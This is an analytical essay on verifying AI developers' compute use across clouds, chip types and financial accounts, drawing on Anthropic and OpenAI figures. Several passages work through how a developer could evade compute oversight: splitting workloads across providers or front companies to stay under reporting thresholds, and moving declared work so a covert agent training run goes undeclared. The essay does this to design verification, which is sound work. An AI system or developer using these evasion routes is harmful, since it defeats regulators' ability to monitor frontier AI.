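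The published figures don't show how much inference this involves. Microsoft's $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI should exclude it, because customers who use the models on Azure pay Microsoft, not OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, but that money paid for OpenAI's own services and may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. Microsoft's cost of running the same models for Azure customers would be in Microsoft's books, combined with Azure's other costs.

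According to 龙, OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it follows the established rules for a principal. Both companies' methods could be correct for the contracts they describe. Even so, a verifier could not directly compare the two companies' compute expense, because Anthropic's figure probably includes the inference sold through clouds, while OpenAI's probably leaves out what Microsoft sells.

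### Counting 100,000 chips once

Suppose a specialist provider owns 100,000 chips and leases them all to a large cloud, which rents them all to a developer. Each company truthfully reports that it has 100,000 chips available. A verifier could count them in three ways:

| Method | Owner | Cloud | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the capacity that each company reports | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
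| Count only the owner's direct customers | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Assign the chips to whoever controls the workload | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Adding the reports together counts each chip three times. Counting chips by direct customer gives the correct total but attributes none of them to the company that used them. The second mistake is harder to notice because the total still matches the number of chips in the building.

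Adding up the providers' revenue causes a similar error. The 100,000 chips supply 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the owner charges the cloud $1.60 per chip-hour and the cloud charges the developer $2, the two providers report revenue of about $1.40 billion and $1.75 billion. A verifier who divided the combined $3.15 billion by $2 would get nearly 1.6 billion chip-hours, 80% too many.

Assigning each chip-hour once, to whoever controls the workload, avoids both errors. The party in control can decide which program runs on the chip and replace it with another. Lenders, landlords and guarantors can't do that while the lease is in good order, and a customer who sends questions to a finished model can't either. Under this rule, the TPUs in the $35 billion financing count toward Anthropic's total for as long as Anthropic decides what they run, even though Fluidstack operates the sites.

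It is harder to tell whose computation it is when the cloud provider also serves the developer's model. Suppose the provider now rents only 50,000 of the chips to the developer, uses 30,000 for its own work, and sells customers access to the developer's model on the other 20,000. Over a year, the three groups of chips supply 438 million, 263 million and 175 million chip-hours, respectively.

If the cloud runs the model as its own service, as Microsoft appears to do with OpenAI's models, the 175 million chip-hours belong to the cloud, and the developer's total is 438 million. If the developer runs the model and the cloud only finds customers and bills them, those hours belong to the developer, whose total rises to 613 million. Customers may see an identical product either way, so the verifier has to find out who can change the program, either from the contract or from the people who operate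 the system.

The developer's declaration must follow the same rule as the estimate. If the cloud runs the model, the developer could spend 263 million of its 438 million chip-hours on permitted work and the other 175 million on a forbidden agent. It could then declare the permitted work plus the 175 million chip-hours that the cloud used to serve its model. All the declared work would be real and the total would match the estimate, but the declaration would omit the agent. To prevent this, the cloud, not the developer, must declare the hours used to serve the model.

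The rule is unclear when two companies share control. A cloud provider might manage the machines while the developer installs and updates the software, so that either could start a different program. The verifier could still assign the computation to one of them in advance and require both to follow that assignment in their declarations. This would prevent double counting, but it would not show which company was responsible if somebody misused the chips.

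The rule also does not identify everyone who builds an agent. A cloud customer could run the agent's software on ordinary servers and send a request to the model at each step. The AI chip-hours would still belong to whichever company ran the model, the cloud or the developer, even though the customer decided to let the agent act without approval.

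## Several clouds and several kinds of chip leave no provider with the whole record

Even when a verifier knows which company controlled a chip, the supplier still holds the record of what that chip did. Anthropic gets chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, and OpenAI has a similar list of suppliers. Each provider can log its own chips but not those of its competitors.

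### What one provider can observe

A provider records chips and hours for billing, and can also measure the chips' power draw and network traffic. It may learn a little more from patterns in this data. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Most of them served customers, but Anthropic also used some for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity. Amazon could probably see that daily pattern without looking at the model.

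If a training run stops on Amazon's chips, Amazon cannot tell from its log whether the developer paused the run, finished it or moved it to Google.

Providers also learn about a customer by negotiating with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs. A provider that knows how much capacity a customer asked for and how much it got can guess at the rest of the customer's compute, but that guess is much weaker evidence than a log.

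Some capacity may not pass through a cloud provider's billing system. Forlini describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. If the rent is fixed, the partner does not need to count chip-hours to send a bill, and Anthropic may hold the most detailed record of use.

### Three providers below one threshold

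Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter. A developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three providers:

> 3 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer is 20% over the threshold, but all three providers can truthfully say they have nothing to report. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation used in the earlier billion-dollar example, each provider supplied about 28 million chip-hours, which is 12,900 chips running for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, each billed the developer about $56 million.

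Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would catch this developer, unless it switched to five providers and used 2.4 × 10²⁵ at each. It would also bring in more customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. To keep the burden down, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting some checks to customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. They concede that a sophisticated actor could get around such checks with front companies whose business would justify heavy use. A developer could also split its computation among three front companies at one provider, just as it could among three providers.

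A spending check works better here because the developer's own ledger should contain all three payments. They total about $167 million, which converts back to 83 million chip-hours and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the ledger lists only dollars, and the chip-hours are in three separate logs.

Whether the developer exceeds a threshold also depends on what the threshold counts. The revoked US order counted the operations in a single training run, so three unrelated runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would each have been below its limit. Under a rule like that, the developer exceeds the threshold only if all three providers were working on the same run.

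### One training run or many separate jobs

The most common way to split a training run between sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a share of the text to process. After each training step, the sites combine their proposed changes to the model so that all copies stay identical.

For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of changes to the parameters is about 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds to send it. If the computation for a step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for the transfer, they work only 11% of the time. A line 100 times as fast cuts the wait to 1.6 seconds.

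The sites can also exchange changes less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their copies. In their tests, training on eight groups of chips worked about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though the models had at most 400 million parameters. If the method worked as well on a trillion-parameter model, the 160-second transfer would happen once every 10,000 seconds and take up less than 2% of the time.

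Developers have already trained models across data centres. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training its largest model on chips in several data centres, which exchanged updates to the model at every step. But Google owned the chips and the network between them. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines that 30 independent contributors supplied across three continents, linked by much slower connections. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, one two-thousandth of the amount in the threshold example.

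Neither case shows that a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP among three competing clouds, though the arithmetic gives no strong reason to think it impossible. Amazon's site for Anthropic is also weak evidence, because Albergotti reports that the site spans three states but not that any single training run did.

A training run is harder to split across different kinds of chip. SpaceX's Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia chips, and in each training step the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. According to Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset, xAI moved its main training work to the more uniform Colossus 2, and Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference. A run split across Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs would have the same problem, and its engineers would also have to make three sets of software produce compatible results.

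Many other workloads need no such coordination. To train an agent by trial and error, a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, let each attempt a task without communicating with the others, and collect the transcripts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would produce 20 trillion tokens with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At four bytes per token, that is 80 terabytes of text. Sending it over 90 days would require a connection of about 10 megabytes per second, which many homes have.

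| Workload | What the sites exchange | How easily it divides |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, merged at every step | Changes to the whole model every few seconds | Only with very fast links |
| One training run, merged occasionally | The same changes every few hours | Shown on small models |
| Agent trials | Transcripts, and now and then a new copy of the model | Easily |
| Synthetic training data | Text | Easily |
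| Serving customers | Requests and replies | Easily |
| Small experiments | Results | Easily, if each fits at one site |

A rule about agents is therefore harder to enforce through provider thresholds than a rule about very large training runs. A covert agent project would need many trials and a lot of synthetic data, and it could buy the computation for these in small pieces almost anywhere. The training itself would need one well-connected site but might use only a small share of the total computation.

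### Adding up different chips

In the threshold example, every provider reported FLOP. Real providers bill for machines or chips, and the units vary. Amazon rents Trainium2 chips in machines of 16, while H100s usually come in machines of eight. Google's "v5p-8" has four TPU chips, because the 8 counts processor cores and each chip has two. Anthropic's agreement with AMD is stated in power, up to two gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*.

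Even a correct count of chips leaves their speed uncertain, because a chip's peak speed is higher when it uses fewer bits for each number, which makes its calculations less precise. Albergotti gives the million Trainium2 chips a potential speed of 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. Amazon's specifications list about that speed for 8-bit numbers but only 0.667 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers. A verifier who used Albergotti's figure for a 16-bit training run would estimate about twice the chips' actual peak speed.

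Nvidia's data sheet can be misread in a similar way. It lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without sparsity, the speed is 0.989 × 10¹⁵, the figure used earlier.

Take a developer that buys 10 million chip-hours each of H100s, Trainium2 chips and Google's Ironwood TPUs. With the published 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation, the formula from the billion-dollar example gives:

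| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (FLOP per second) | FLOP from 10 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.667 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Google Ironwood | 2.307 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |

The TPUs are a third of the chip-hours and well over half of the computation. AMD's MI355X, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, would contribute slightly more than the Ironwood chips. The total also moves a good deal with the assumptions:

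| Assumption | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation on every chip | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Every chip counted as an H100 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% utilisation on Ironwood, 30% on Trainium2 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% utilisation on Ironwood, 50% on Trainium2 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation on every chip | 1.14 × 10²⁶ |

Average utilisation is 40% in every row, yet the highest total is more than 2.5 times the lowest. Changing the number format alone raises the developer's total from well below 10²⁶ FLOP to above it. The old US threshold covered operations in any format, so a developer that trained in 8-bit numbers could reach it with half as many chip-hours as with 16-bit numbers.

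A verifier who knew only that the developer had bought 30 million chip-hours would be even worse off. The total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the hours were on Trainium2 and 10²⁶ if all were on Ironwood. A verifier could not resolve this for Anthropic from its registration statement, in which Tom's Hardware found no percentage split between the four kinds of chip the company uses and no breakdown of the Amazon spending by chip.

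Total spending may be a better measure of compute than total chip-hours, because faster chips usually cost more. At illustrative prices of $2 an hour for the H100, $1 for the Trainium2 and $4 for the Ironwood, a dollar buys between 0.7 and 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on any of the three, while a chip-hour provides between 1.0 and 3.3 × 10¹⁸. If the verifier knows what the developer spent but not on which chips, the mix of chips therefore matters less than it seems, though private discounts could easily make spending a less reliable measure.

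### When work moves after the purchase

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the registration statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Forlini describes the software behind this, a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns each workload to particular chips at a particular provider. Anthropic does not say how it divides the compute between training, research and serving customers.

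A contract's stated purpose therefore does not reliably show what the chips were used for. Suppose a developer buys 100 million chip-hours from one provider to serve customers and 100 million from another for research, but customers need only 60 million. The developer can move 40 million chip-hours of its declared research to the first provider and use the 40 million this frees at the second to train a forbidden agent.

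A verifier who visited the first provider would find some research on chips bought for serving, and the developer could truthfully explain that it had moved the work. At the second provider, all the chips would be running what looked like research, as the contract had led everyone to expect. The verifier could find the discrepancy only by adding the two providers' totals. Together they supplied 200 million chip-hours, 40 million more than the declared work used.

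Moving work also causes false alarms. If an honest developer declared 50 million chip-hours at each of three providers but used 70, 50 and 30 million, a verifier who checked the providers separately would find an excess of 20 million at one and a shortfall of 20 million at another. These would cancel out only if the chips were identical, because the same job takes a different number of chip-hours on different chips. At equal utilisation, a job that needs 10 million H100-hours would need about 14.8 million on Trainium2 or 4.3 million on Ironwood. The verifier should therefore compare FLOP rather than chip-hours when work has moved.

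A developer can't move workloads freely between kinds of chip, because software written for one runs badly or not at all on another until engineers adapt it. In Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, analyst Patrick Moorhead said that switching remains difficult, particularly for training, and that only the largest AI companies have the resources for it. A record of which software the developer had adapted for each chip would therefore help a verifier rule out some workloads.

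That help may not last. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had adapted one Anthropic model to AMD's MI355X in about three days, which it estimated would once have taken six to 12 months. As Tom's Hardware notes, the claim covers only prompt processing, the step in which a model reads its input, at "a useful level of performance". Anthropic has not said how fast the model ran compared with the same model on Nvidia's chips, or whether the three days included the step that writes the reply. It did not claim to have moved training in three days, which would matter more to a verifier.

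### OpenAI's move away from one cloud

When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, a verifier with access to Microsoft's records could have seen nearly all of OpenAI's compute. The arrangement loosened in stages. In June 2024, Oracle agreed to supply extra capacity for OpenAI as an extension of Microsoft's Azure, so OpenAI still got that capacity through Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it the business before going elsewhere.

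OpenAI then bought computing capacity directly from CoreWeave and reportedly arranged to rent more from Google. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal that October, and OpenAI signed its first large contract with Amazon within days.

| Period | Microsoft's position | Who could have seen most of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to mid-2024 | Exclusive provider | Microsoft |
| Mid-2024 to January 2025 | Exclusive provider, with extra capacity from Oracle | Microsoft, if Oracle shared its usage data |
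| January to October 2025 | Right of first refusal | Perhaps Microsoft, for older capacity and proposed new contracts |
| Since October 2025 | One provider among several | OpenAI |

The right of first refusal probably gave Microsoft more information than an ordinary supplier has, including the size of at least some contracts that OpenAI wanted to sign with other companies. Microsoft would not have learned how OpenAI used that capacity, but it could have told a verifier which other providers to ask.

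OpenAI may soon spread its compute even more widely. Mint reports, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI intends to buy chips from Google, though the terms were unsettled. It also reports that OpenAI has announced plans to start using chips of its own design in 2026. If OpenAI ran either kind in its own data centres, no cloud provider would have a log of their use.

### Ordinary reasons to use several providers

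Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI left its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft to hide anything. Computing capacity has been scarce. dpa-AFX reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined, and that the three companies increasingly regarded it as a competitor. A developer in that position has to buy capacity wherever it can.

Depending on one supplier is also risky. Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if its compute "is curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to Reuters. A supplier that sells competing models might keep scarce chips for itself, and a fault or construction delay could halt a customer's work if it had no other supplier.

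Having an alternative helps with the price too. According to Mint, Moorhead told Business Insider that a customer able to shift work across four kinds of chip "negotiates very differently" from one that cannot. Some chips also suit some jobs better. Anthropic gave this reason when it announced a larger TPU deal in 2026, writing that it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them".

Developers have so many good reasons to use several clouds that the number of providers is very weak evidence of whether a developer is honest. Suppose that 90% of honest large developers use several clouds, that every dishonest one does, and that a verifier initially puts the chance of dishonesty at 5%. Learning that the developer uses several clouds should raise that estimate to only about 5.5%.

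The evidence might be slightly stronger for a small company. Mint quotes another analyst, Gil Luria, who doubts that adapting software to several kinds of chip is worth the effort for smaller developers. But a start-up might use three clouds simply because all three gave it free credits. A verifier would have much better grounds for suspicion if the ledger showed payments to a provider the developer had not declared.

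## What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI allow one to reconstruct

A developer's own accounts include the total it paid all its providers, which no single provider can calculate. Anthropic's accounts are now public, so an outsider can try to reconcile a real company's spending. OpenAI's accounts are still private, so estimates of its spending have to come from leaks, budgets and Microsoft's reports.

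### Anthropic's half-year, line by line

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Tom's Hardware explains that compute is part of all three of Anthropic's main costs, which are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Research and development covers training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing presumably covers compute for free users of Claude and fees to partners.

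Subtracting the compute that serves users leaves the compute for everything else:

| Line | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all workloads | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's interim accounts |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's interim accounts, as cost of revenue |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
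| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

These figures are probably all unaudited. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the nine-month accounts in the November amendment are unaudited, and the half-year accounts they replaced presumably were too. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning for a preliminary prospectus that its information "is not complete and may be changed".

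The reported figures are at least consistent. Forlini gives a compute cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and Tom's Hardware reports $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. Dividing the quarter's revenue of $11.555 billion by $2.08 gives $5.56 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that this cost had risen 300% in a year, so it was about $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That leaves $0.94 billion for the first quarter of 2025. Dividing that quarter's revenue by $0.94 billion gives the $0.40 per compute dollar that Tom's Hardware reports. Since all these outlets took their numbers from the same filing, their agreement makes a copying error unlikely, but the filing itself could still be wrong.

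The $0.64 billion for free access is the least reliable figure in the table. For the first half of 2025, Tom's Hardware puts the maximum at $119 million, almost the same as the $120 million Hindustan Times gives for all sales, marketing and partnership costs. Tom's Hardware seems to have treated nearly the whole category as possible free access. In the first half of 2026, the category reached $3.2 billion, of which $2.7 billion came from an increase in partner fees, so everything else, including salaries and advertising, cost at most about $0.5 billion. If free access belongs in this category, it must have cost less than $0.64 billion, and the remainder was probably above $6 billion.

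Cost of revenue could also include expenses other than compute, such as payment processing fees. If so, serving customers used less than $2.38 billion of compute, and the remainder was even larger. For both reasons, "at least $5.93 billion" is a reasonable description of the remainder.

Converting Anthropic's whole research budget into chip-hours, rather than only the $5.93 billion of it spent on compute, would nearly double the estimate. The company had $16.286 billion of revenue and a $693 million operating loss, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting cost of revenue and sales and marketing leaves about $11.4 billion for research and administration, of which a little more than half was compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $11.4 billion would buy 5.7 billion chip-hours, while $5.93 billion buys about 3.0 billion.

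### Converting the remainder into chips

Anthropic does not publish the average price it pays for a chip-hour. At illustrative prices of $1.50 and $3, the remainder would buy

> $5.93 billion ÷ $1.50 ≈ 4.0 billion chip-hours
>
> $5.93 billion ÷ $3.00 ≈ 2.0 billion chip-hours.

The half-year had 4,344 hours, so this equals about 910,000 or 455,000 chips running throughout. At the peak speed and 40% utilisation from the earlier billion-dollar example, those chips would perform a total of 5.7 × 10²⁷ or 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

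Neither price is a measured limit on the average Anthropic paid, which depends on how much of its compute it bought at short notice, at higher prices. In the third quarter, the $5.0 billion of short-term purchases made up about half of its compute spending, which Epoch AI researcher Josh You puts at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If long-term capacity cost $2 per chip-hour and short-term capacity $4, that spending would have bought about 3.65 billion chip-hours. A verifier who assumed $2 for all of it would calculate 4.9 billion, a third too many.

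SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee in May and June, so Anthropic owed it less than the full $2.5 billion for those two months. SpaceX may have charged less per chip-hour, or it may only have delivered fewer chips, which makes the price in the first half of the year harder to work out.

Spending also grew quickly within the half-year, with about 62% of it in the second quarter. If research took the same share of compute in both quarters and the price stayed at $2, the remainder would represent about 520,000 chips in the first quarter and 840,000 in the second, so any figure for the whole half-year averages two fleets of quite different sizes.

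Because of this growth, a small mismatch in dates between a developer's declaration and its accounts can look like a large shortfall. You calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, which is about 12% a month. If the declaration covered a period one month earlier than the accounts, it would be about $1 billion short for the half-year even if it were honest. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 500 million chip-hours, as many as the developer in the billion-dollar example bought in a year.

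Anthropic's compute expense is still better evidence than its payments would be, because it follows delivery fairly closely. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic telling investors that it recognises compute costs as the capacity "becomes available". Payments may come later. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half despite the operating loss, and NDTV Profit reports that this was partly because of the timing of payments to suppliers.

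Available chips may be idle, though, and the expense includes more than chips. "Infrastructure" presumably includes storage, ordinary processors and network connections. If these made up 10% of the remainder, the estimates would fall to about 3.6 or 1.8 billion chip-hours. Leases could instead make the estimates too low. If Anthropic's accountants treat an equipment lease as a purchase financed by a loan, they record part of the rent as interest, probably outside compute expense.

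### What the remainder contains

If Anthropic had to declare its research compute, a verifier could compare the declaration with the remainder, but the result would depend on the assumed price of a chip-hour. Suppose Anthropic declared 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the half-year. At $1.50 per chip-hour, 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have no declared use, which would support an accusation against Anthropic. At $3, Anthropic would seem to have declared about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP more than it could have run, which would suggest a missing supplier.

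Even if the verifier knew the price exactly, they could not tell a declared model from an undeclared agent project in the remainder, because both would appear as research compute with no separate line for each project. Under the same assumptions, a workload of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $104 million at $1.50 or $208 million at $3, or 1.8% to 3.5% of the remainder. The estimate for free access ranges from almost nothing to $0.64 billion, which is wide enough to cover the cost of three to six such workloads.

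The remainder also includes spending on agents that Anthropic uses openly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. If a law allowed supervised coding assistants but banned autonomous agents, a rise in internal use would not show which of the two had grown.

A verifier might try to account for the remainder by estimating the computation needed to train each model that Anthropic has released. This would leave a large gap even at an honest company. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. It later made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose IPO documents give their spending on research compute. Epoch had expected companies that follow the leaders to need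 fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax fitted that pattern and Z.ai did not, and Epoch considers three companies too few to settle the question. A verifier therefore has no normal ratio of experiments to final runs to compare a fourth company with.

### Amazon's bill compared with the whole

Before Anthropic published any accounts, a leak gave an idea of what a single provider's records would contain. In October 2025, the technology writer Ed Zitron reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud, AWS, in the first nine months of that year. The total for all providers came out a year later, when a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion.

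Dividing one figure by the other suggests that Amazon supplied 36% of Anthropic's compute. But Zitron's figure covers nine months and the Journal's covers twelve, and spending was rising fast. The amended filing allows a fairer comparison. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, which implies

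> $14.4 billion ÷ 3.29 ≈ $4.4 billion

for the first nine months of 2025. The AWS bill was about 61% of that. Zitron also published monthly figures, and those for January to June add up to about $1.44 billion, or 62% of the $2.33 billion that Anthropic reported for the same six months. The last quarter of 2025 must have cost about $2.9 billion, and leaving it out of one side of the comparison accounts for the whole difference between 36% and 61%.

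A verifier with complete access to Amazon's records, but no other provider's, would have missed about $1.7 billion of Anthropic's spending in nine months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 860 million chip-hours. Google is the most likely supplier of much of it, because Anthropic was already using Google's TPUs, but Anthropic's accounts do not break the expense down by provider.

The 61% is uncertain. Zitron relied on leaked information that neither company has published. The AWS bill could include storage and other services that Anthropic records elsewhere, and an invoice for one month may become an expense in another. The two figures could also differ if the bill showed prices before Anthropic applied its credits. The public record does not show whether any of this happened. The share is almost the same over six months and nine, which is mildly reassuring, but it would also be stable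 if the leaked figures were consistently 20% too high.

Zitron compared the bill with Anthropic's revenue, which he estimated from press reports at $2.55 billion. Anthropic's accounts later showed revenue of $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025 and, as Rijo reports, $1.382 billion for the third quarter. The total of $2.545 billion is about $5 million below his estimate. This match is little evidence that the AWS figures are accurate, because they came from a different source.

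Estimates based on the whole company were also fairly accurate. In December 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic expected about $4.5 billion of revenue for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implied costs of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI used these figures to break down the costs. It could not separate staff costs from the rest, but it estimated compute at $6.8 billion, according to Longport. The later figure of $7.3 billion is 7% higher. An error of that size before the books have closed is very good for an investor, but a verifier would be missing $0.5 billion of compute, which would buy 250 million chip-hours at $2 each, enough for more than three workloads of 10²⁶ FLOP.

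Suppliers' accounts would have been a poor substitute for those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's multi-year deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

### OpenAI's budget and its Azure bills

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, so outsiders cannot read its 2025 financial statements. The best starting point is a budget figure from Epoch AI, which reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, more than twice Anthropic's $7.3 billion, which fits Epoch's separate judgement that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute that year.

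At $2 per chip-hour, $17 billion would buy 8.5 billion chip-hours, or about 970,000 chips running all year. An estimate based on electric power is similar. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If those were the levels at the end of each year, the average during 2025 was about 1.25 gigawatts, which would run 960,000 chips at 1.3 kilowatts each. The match is partly luck, because the price, the power per chip and the path of growth are assumptions, but it makes it unlikely that the estimate is off by a factor of three.

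Epoch AI has also tried to estimate compute without starting from spending. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how it estimates the capacity that five large developers use, rather than the capacity they own. In another article, Epoch AI tentatively puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably account for less than half, so even a perfect check on all five would miss most of the world's AI compute.

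Dividing OpenAI's total by purpose is harder. For 2024, Epoch estimated about $7 billion of compute spending, with $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for inference. In November 2025, Zitron published what he described as OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, and the figure for 2024 was much higher than Epoch's:

| Figure | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 2024 | About $5 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
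| Inference | 2024 | About $2 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Inference on Azure | 2024 | $3.76 billion | Documents seen by Zitron |
| Inference on Azure | January to September 2025 | $8.67 billion | Documents seen by Zitron |
| All compute | 2025 | About $17 billion | A third of OpenAI's 2026 budget |

The 2025 figures are also hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it spent about $11 billion of the $17 billion in the first nine months. After inference on Azure, little more than $2 billion of that would remain for all training and research, plus inference anywhere else. Yet Epoch put research and training at $5 billion for all of 2024, and there is no sign that OpenAI cut that spending. The Information reported research and development costs of $6.7 billion for the first half of 2025 alone, though that includes salaries.

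Cloud credits could explain the discrepancy. A person familiar with the matter told TechCrunch that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits from Microsoft's investment, and for inference mostly in cash. If the $17 billion budget counts only cash, training paid for with credits would come on top of it. Those credits can't exceed Microsoft's total funding, which had reached $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, and OpenAI must have used some of that in earlier years.

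The label "inference" could also be misleading, because running agent trials and generating synthetic training data are technically inference. If Azure's billing system put this work under inference, the inference bill would include research that Epoch counted separately.

If credits paid for training, OpenAI used more compute than its budget suggests, and the estimated total is too low. If Azure counted research as inference, the total may be right and only the split between research and inference is wrong. A verifier could check the first possibility against Microsoft's record of credits used, and the second against a description of the jobs behind the inference charges. Without them, the documents fit either explanation, or a mixture of both. The smoothness assumption could also be wrong, or Zitron's figures could leave out discounts.

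Zitron's documents also conflict with earlier reporting on OpenAI's revenue. They put Microsoft's share of that revenue, reportedly 20%, at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025, which implies revenue of about $4.3 billion. The Information had reported $4.3 billion for the first six months alone. TechCrunch's source said that the $865.8 million was a net figure, after Microsoft had deducted what it owed OpenAI from Bing and Azure sales. If OpenAI's revenue for the nine months was $8 billion, for example, Microsoft's share would have been $1.6 billion and the deduction about $0.7 billion. This explanation is plausible and matches the size of the gap, but it rests on one anonymous source, and Microsoft does not publish the deduction.

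### What Microsoft's share of the spending shows

Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, a period split evenly between OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 budget years. If OpenAI's spending tripled smoothly between those two years, its compute for the twelve months would have cost about $29 billion. Some of the $24.1 billion was revenue share. If that share was $4 billion, for illustration, the remaining $20 billion for Azure would be about 69% of the estimated compute cost. If it was $7 billion, Azure would account for 59%.

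Cape Fear Advisors' calculation that 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft is consistent with this. Cost of revenue normally leaves out training and research, some of which OpenAI may run on other clouds. It may also include the revenue share. For example, if a developer has $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of cost of revenue, and 81% of that cost goes to one provider, the provider receives $4.86 billion. If $2 billion of that is a 20% revenue share, only $2.86 billion pays for services. Converting the full $4.86 billion at $2 per chip-hour would overestimate the compute by 1 billion chip-hours.

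### Why OpenAI's losses do not reveal its compute

Microsoft's accounts contain one more figure about OpenAI, and it has attracted more attention than the revenue. Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake, which means that it records a share of OpenAI's profit or loss as its own. An outsider can reverse the calculation:

> OpenAI's loss ≈ Microsoft's recorded share of the loss ÷ Microsoft's ownership share.

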